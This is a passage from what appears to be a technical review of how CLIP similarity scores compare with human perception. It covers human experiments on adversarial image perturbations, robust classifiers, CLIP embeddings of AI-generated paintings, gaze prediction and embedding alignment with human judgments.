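In their first experiment, 38 people saw each picture briefly, followed by a high-contrast mask, and chose between the picture's true class and the target class, such as dog and cat. The perturbation changed pixel values by up to 32 brightness steps. For comparison, the team added the same perturbation upside down, which keeps its strength but removes most of its effect on networks. People made more errors with the upright perturbation.

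A perturbation that strong could also have hidden details that distinguish a dog from a cat. Even with unlimited time, people made errors on the cat and dog pictures 13.5% of the time with the upright perturbation and 8.9% with the flipped one. The team accepts that hidden details may explain part of the effect.

The later experiments used weaker perturbations and no time limit. People saw two altered versions of one photograph side by side and chose the one that looked more like a given class. Since both versions showed the same thing, the obvious content couldn't decide the answer. The last column gives 95% confidence intervals:

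| Experiment | What people compared | Largest change, in brightness steps | Effect, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | true class or target class, after a brief view | 32 | 4 to 9 more errors than with the flipped perturbation |
| 2 | a version altered towards its true class and one altered away from it | 2 to 16 | 3 to 5 above chance |
| 3 | a version altered towards the target and one with the mirrored perturbation | 2 to 16 | 5 to 7 above chance |
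| 4 | versions altered towards two different targets | 2 to 16 | 5 to 7 above chance |
| 5 | versions made with two types of network for the same target | 16 | 10 to 13 above chance, in favour of self-attention |

Experiments 2 to 4 make up for one another's weaknesses. In experiment 2, a perturbation might make a cat look more like a cat just by sharpening the picture. The mirrored perturbation in experiment 3 has the same statistics as the original, but people might still choose whichever version looks more distorted. In experiment 4, people answered two different questions about the same pair, such as which picture looked more like a cat and which looked more like a truck. Someone who always preferred the sharper or noisier picture would give the same answer to both, but people's answers changed with the question. However, the questions can seem absurd, for instance when both pictures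 show only an omelette.

The effect grew with the size of the perturbation but was reliable even at 2 brightness steps. At that size, people in experiment 4 chose the version that matched the perturbation 52% of the time. A network that the team hadn't used to make the perturbations did so 85.3% of the time. To compare these figures, suppose that the perturbation decides a share $p$ of the answers and the rest are guesses:

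$$p + \frac{1-p}{2} = 0.52 \;\Rightarrow\; p = 0.04, \qquad p + \frac{1-p}{2} = 0.853 \;\Rightarrow\; p \approx 0.71.$$

By this estimate, the perturbation determined 4% of people's answers and 71% of the network's. Distinguishing such a small effect from chance took a large experiment, with about 390 people. The pictures that most influenced an independent network were only slightly more likely to influence people, with correlations between 0.13 and 0.29 in experiments 2 to 4.

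The 52% reflects a slight effect of the perturbation on how people compared two nearly identical pictures. It doesn't show that anyone saw a cat in an omelette. When people classified single altered pictures, they made few errors even at 16 brightness steps. If they had been asked to describe the pictures freely, the perturbation would probably have had no effect on their answers.

In Experiment 5, people preferred pictures made with a self-attention network, the type used in vision transformers, to those made with a convolutional network. This may be partly because the self-attention network's perturbations contained stronger edges, though people's preferences correlated only weakly (0.16) with the difference in edge strength. The self-attention network also relied somewhat more on shape. Many CLIP models use self-attention too, so pictures optimized on them might influence people similarly,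 but the experiment didn't test this.

### Larger effects with robust classifiers

Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023), in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, got much larger effects by using adversarially trained classifiers. Their 119 participants saw each picture for 200 milliseconds and chose among nine animal categories.

The team limited the total length of the perturbation, $\lVert\delta\rVert_2$, to 30. Over the 150,528 values of a 224×224 picture, this amounts to

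$$\frac{30}{\sqrt{150{,}528}} \approx 0.077,$$

or about 20 brightness steps per value (as a root mean square). That is ten times the smallest change that Veerabadran and colleagues tested, though still far less than the typical distance of 130 between two ImageNet photographs.

When a robust ResNet-50 classifier guided the perturbation, people chose the target category 60% of the time, compared with about 11% for guessing. When the perturbation only had to move the picture away from its true category, about 90% of people's answers were wrong. Perturbations from an ordinary ResNet-50, within the same size limit, did not make people more likely to choose the target. Blending in a real photograph of the target didn't work either, so the size of the change can't explain the result. The robust classifier's gradient pointed towards changes people could interpret.

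People's answers changed little with viewing time between 100 and 800 milliseconds. People were less sensitive than the networks, and needed a perturbation about twice as strong to make a similar number of errors to an independently trained robust classifier.

When the team started from random noise, people chose the target 70% of the time, more often than with photographs, although the pictures for some categories were often unconvincing. A picture made from noise contains no original animal that people could choose instead of the target. The nine fixed options probably helped too, because people could choose whichever one best fit a vague shape. Fewer people might have named the animal without the list.

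Despite such results, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) found in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* that robust classifiers and people often draw the line between categories in different places. They searched the latent codes of an image generator for pictures on which two robust classifiers confidently disagreed, such as a picture that one classified as "lion" and the other as "race car". Sixty people then chose between the two answers, with ten people judging each of the 1,008 pictures.

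The majority answer of the other viewers predicted a person's choice 85% to 87% of the time. The four classifiers agreed with people 48.6% to 51.3% of the time on pictures made so that two classifiers would give different answers. A person's answer always matched exactly one of those two, so the four rates had to average about 50%. The useful result is that no classifier did much better than the others. One that shared people's categories could have agreed with them about 86% of the time, which would have lowered the other classifiers' rates.

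Seventeen other robust classifiers are a fairer comparison because they were not used to make the pictures. They agreed with individual people 67.3% of the time on average, while two people agreed with each other 81.3% of the time. The more robust classifiers did not agree with people more often. The pictures were deliberately difficult, so agreement on ordinary photographs may be higher.

The two studies are compatible. Adversarial training controls what a classifier does close to its training photographs, which can be enough to make its gradients meaningful to people. It does little to determine where the category boundaries lie for pictures less like those photographs. Croce and colleagues found that robust CLIP encoders match human similarity judgments better, but the encoders' categories may still differ from people's.

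### Moving paintings through CLIP's space

*On the Separation of Human and AI-Generated Images in CLIP Embedding Space* (Asperti, 2026) finds the directions along which CLIP embeddings of human-made and AI-generated paintings vary most. The two groups largely separate along the first two directions, although CLIP never received labels for the groups.

If $\mu$ is the average embedding and $v_1$ the main direction, a painting's position along it is

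$$p_1(x) = \big(f(x)-\mu\big)\cdot v_1.$$

Gradient ascent then changes the pixels of an AI-generated painting to move it along this direction. It changes no pixel value by more than 0.05 (about 13 brightness steps), and a penalty discourages isolated specks. Asperti also reports that human-made paintings are easy to move in the opposite direction.

Four example paintings moved by 0.21 to 0.47 in the plane of the two directions. Since the embeddings have length 1, a move of at least 0.47 means that the cosine between the old and new embedding is at most

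$$1 - \frac{0.47^2}{2} \approx 0.89.$$

Converting the AI-generated paintings to grayscale gave an average cosine of about 0.90, so the perturbation changed this painting's embedding about as much as removing all the colour usually does, or more. But this example isn't typical. Across all the AI-generated paintings, the average move along the main direction was 0.079, possibly because that experiment also concentrated the changes around edges and textures.

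Asperti calls the changes nearly imperceptible and supports this with example pictures. Viewers looking for alterations might notice some, as they did with M-Attack-V2's pictures. Still, the paintings clearly changed far less to a person's eye than they did by CLIP's score.

The perturbations alone don't establish the paper's larger conclusion that CLIP relies on visual evidence largely inaccessible to people, because an optimizer can use faint patterns to move an embedding in a direction that normally depends on something visible. The separation between the two groups mostly survived grayscale conversion and shrinking to 112×112 pixels. A classifier still told the groups apart with 94% accuracy from crops 40% as wide as the painting's shorter side. The usual separation therefore seems to depend on medium-sized structure. Statistics describing contrast at several scales predicted about 60%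 of the variation along each of the two directions. Shrinking the altered paintings the same way would show whether their displacement also depends on this structure.

### Where people look as they hear a sentence

CLIP can agree with people about ordinary scenes in unexpected ways. In a 1999 experiment, Gerry Altmann and Yuki Kamide recorded where people looked in a picture while they listened to a sentence. After "The boy will eat", people tended to look at the cake before they heard the word "cake". After "The boy will move", they looked at several movable objects, such as a toy train and a ball.

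Shankar, von der Malsburg and Padó (2026), in *Off-the-Shelf Language-Vision Encoders Predict Human Gaze Preferences in Visual World Experiments*, looked for the same pattern in four CLIP models, using the 18 original scenes. They divided the score for a picture and a sentence into contributions $A_{ij}$ from every word $i$ and patch $j$:

$$s(x,c) \approx \sum_{i,j} A_{ij}.$$

At each point in the sentence, they summed the contributions of the words so far, set negative values to zero and rescaled the rest to add up to 1. They then subtracted the average for the other objects from the value for the target, such as the cake.

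Before the sentence named the target, a verb like "eat" raised this difference by 0.27 more than a verb like "move". Once the sentence named it, the verb's effect was only 0.03. How much an object stands out can't explain this, because it doesn't depend on the sentence. The text encoder alone showed only a weak trend in the same direction.

The study compared CLIP with the known pattern from 1999, not with new eye-tracking recordings. It also examined how the score is distributed over the picture, not the score itself. The effect may simply come from captions that mention "eat" and food together. Shankar and colleagues point out that the design can't rule out this explanation for people either.

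The finding is compatible with CLIP's poor binding, because a model can connect "eat" with a cake regardless of who is eating. Changing the person in the sentence while keeping the verb would test this. In a scene about a chef slicing a fish, the best of the four models failed to find the fish even after the sentence had named it.

### Training embeddings on human judgments

When people and encoders group pictures differently, human judgments can serve as training data. *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels* (Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues, 2024) does this with a method called AligNet. The team first fitted a linear transformation with an offset to a large encoder's embeddings so that they better predicted people's odd-one-out choices. This model then judged many new sets of three ImageNet pictures, and the team fine-tuned other encoders, including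 SigLIP's image encoder, to reproduce its judgments.

The team also collected new human judgments for three types of comparison. Guessing would be right 33% of the time:

| Comparison | Encoders before training | Encoders after training | Agreement among people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broadly different categories | 36% to 57% | 66% to 69% | 62% |
| Small differences within a category | 46% to 63% | 59% to 63% | 66% |
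| Two pictures from one category, one from another | 70% to 94% | up to 93% | 89% |

An encoder can agree with people more often than they agree with each other because the team compared it with the majority answer, which is easier to predict than one person's choice.

The encoders differed most from people in how they grouped broad categories. One encoder placed lizards close to some plants and fruits, which resemble them in texture, colour or background. After training, it placed lizards closer to other animals. Before training, SigLIP's encoder was already right 82% of the time when two pictures came from the same category.

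With only a simple transformation, the starting model reached 61.7% on the original human judgments, where the estimated limit was 66.7%. Much of the information must already have been in its embeddings, as with the colour arrangements that LABCLIP recovered. *Can neural networks model the human perception of geometric shapes?* found that the middle layers of vision transformers trained on image-text pairs best matched human behaviour with shapes. CLIP similarity, however, uses only the final output.

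AligNet also improved accuracy by up to 9.5 points on unaltered photographs that networks often misclassify. This gain isn't evidence that it resists optimized perturbations, and its image comparisons don't show whether a caption's score would come closer to a human judgment.

### Three kinds of disagreement

The differences between people and the score fall into three kinds, which call for different tests:

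| Disagreement | Example | Useful question for people |
|---|---|---|
| The score is high, but people don't see the target | a photograph with a small optimized perturbation | "What does this picture show?" |
| People see the target, but the score is low | a pot near the edge of a picture of a chair | "Which objects are in this picture?" |
| People and the score agree on the objects but not on how they relate | a red cube and a blue sphere, with the colours swapped in the caption | "Which of these two captions is right?" |

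The noise images in CLIP's perceptual manifolds are extreme cases of images that score high for content people don't see. *MAME*, an experiment that adapts pictures to viewers' responses, found that people and networks agreed on high-level image features but diverged on low-level ones. The low-level disagreement is a likely source of such scores, since an optimizer with a small budget works mainly with fine, low-level patterns.

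A visible target can get a low score even in an image that hasn't been optimized. "Low" here means lower than the score for a wrong or less complete caption, since even good matches score only about 0.3. The missed fish is one example, and off-centre objects that CLIP's pooled vector underweights are another. A person who compared only the scores could reject a picture that shows exactly what the caption describes.

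Disagreements about relations are easy to miss in free descriptions, because people may mention a cube and a sphere without saying which is red. Asking people to choose between two captions works better. *Kernel-based Unsupervised Embedding Alignment for Enhanced Visual Representation in Vision-language Models* (2025) reports results on pairs of pictures that CLIP encodes as similar although they visibly differ, for example in orientation, number or position. CLIP's ViT-B/16 averaged 12.6% on these pairs, and 15.6% after training to bring its embeddings closer to DINOv2's. The pairs were chosen because CLIP fails on them, so these figures don't show how often it fails on ordinary pictures.

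People and the score also disagree about the relation between an apple and the "iPod" label on it, because people understand that the label doesn't turn the apple into an iPod.

Reducing one kind of disagreement need not reduce the others. A robust encoder, for example, can still ignore which object is red.

### Whether the score tracked meaning to begin with

One reading of this evidence is that CLIP similarity tracks meaning on ordinary pictures but stops doing so when someone optimizes for it. CLIPScore's results support this, since it almost always rated a correct human caption above a wrong one. The gaze study also found that the score tends to depend on the relevant object. Optimized perturbations shift people's choices a little too, so such a shift alone can't prove that a judgment is unrelated to meaning.

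The opposing view is that the score has only ever measured features that usually accompany meaning. CLIP's errors with word order, negation and off-centre objects support this view because they occur in images that haven't been optimized. A measure of meaning should change when the meaning changes and stay nearly the same when it doesn't, and CLIP similarity often does neither.

The CLIP score responds to much of what people recognize in a picture, particularly its main objects and setting, as the recognizable pictures from Direct Ascent Synthesis and robust CLIP encoders show. It is much less reliable for how objects are related, how many there are and which are absent. It fails in these ways even on ordinary pictures, which weren't optimized to raise the score, so optimization can't be the cause.

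It is less clear how well people and the score still agree on main objects after an image has been optimized. Veerabadran, Gaziv, Reznik and their colleagues all used classifiers. For a direct comparison, researchers could repeat Veerabadran and colleagues' paired-choice experiment with images optimized on ordinary and robust CLIP. Adding captions with swapped relations would show whether the perturbations influence only which objects people favour, or also how people think those objects are arranged.
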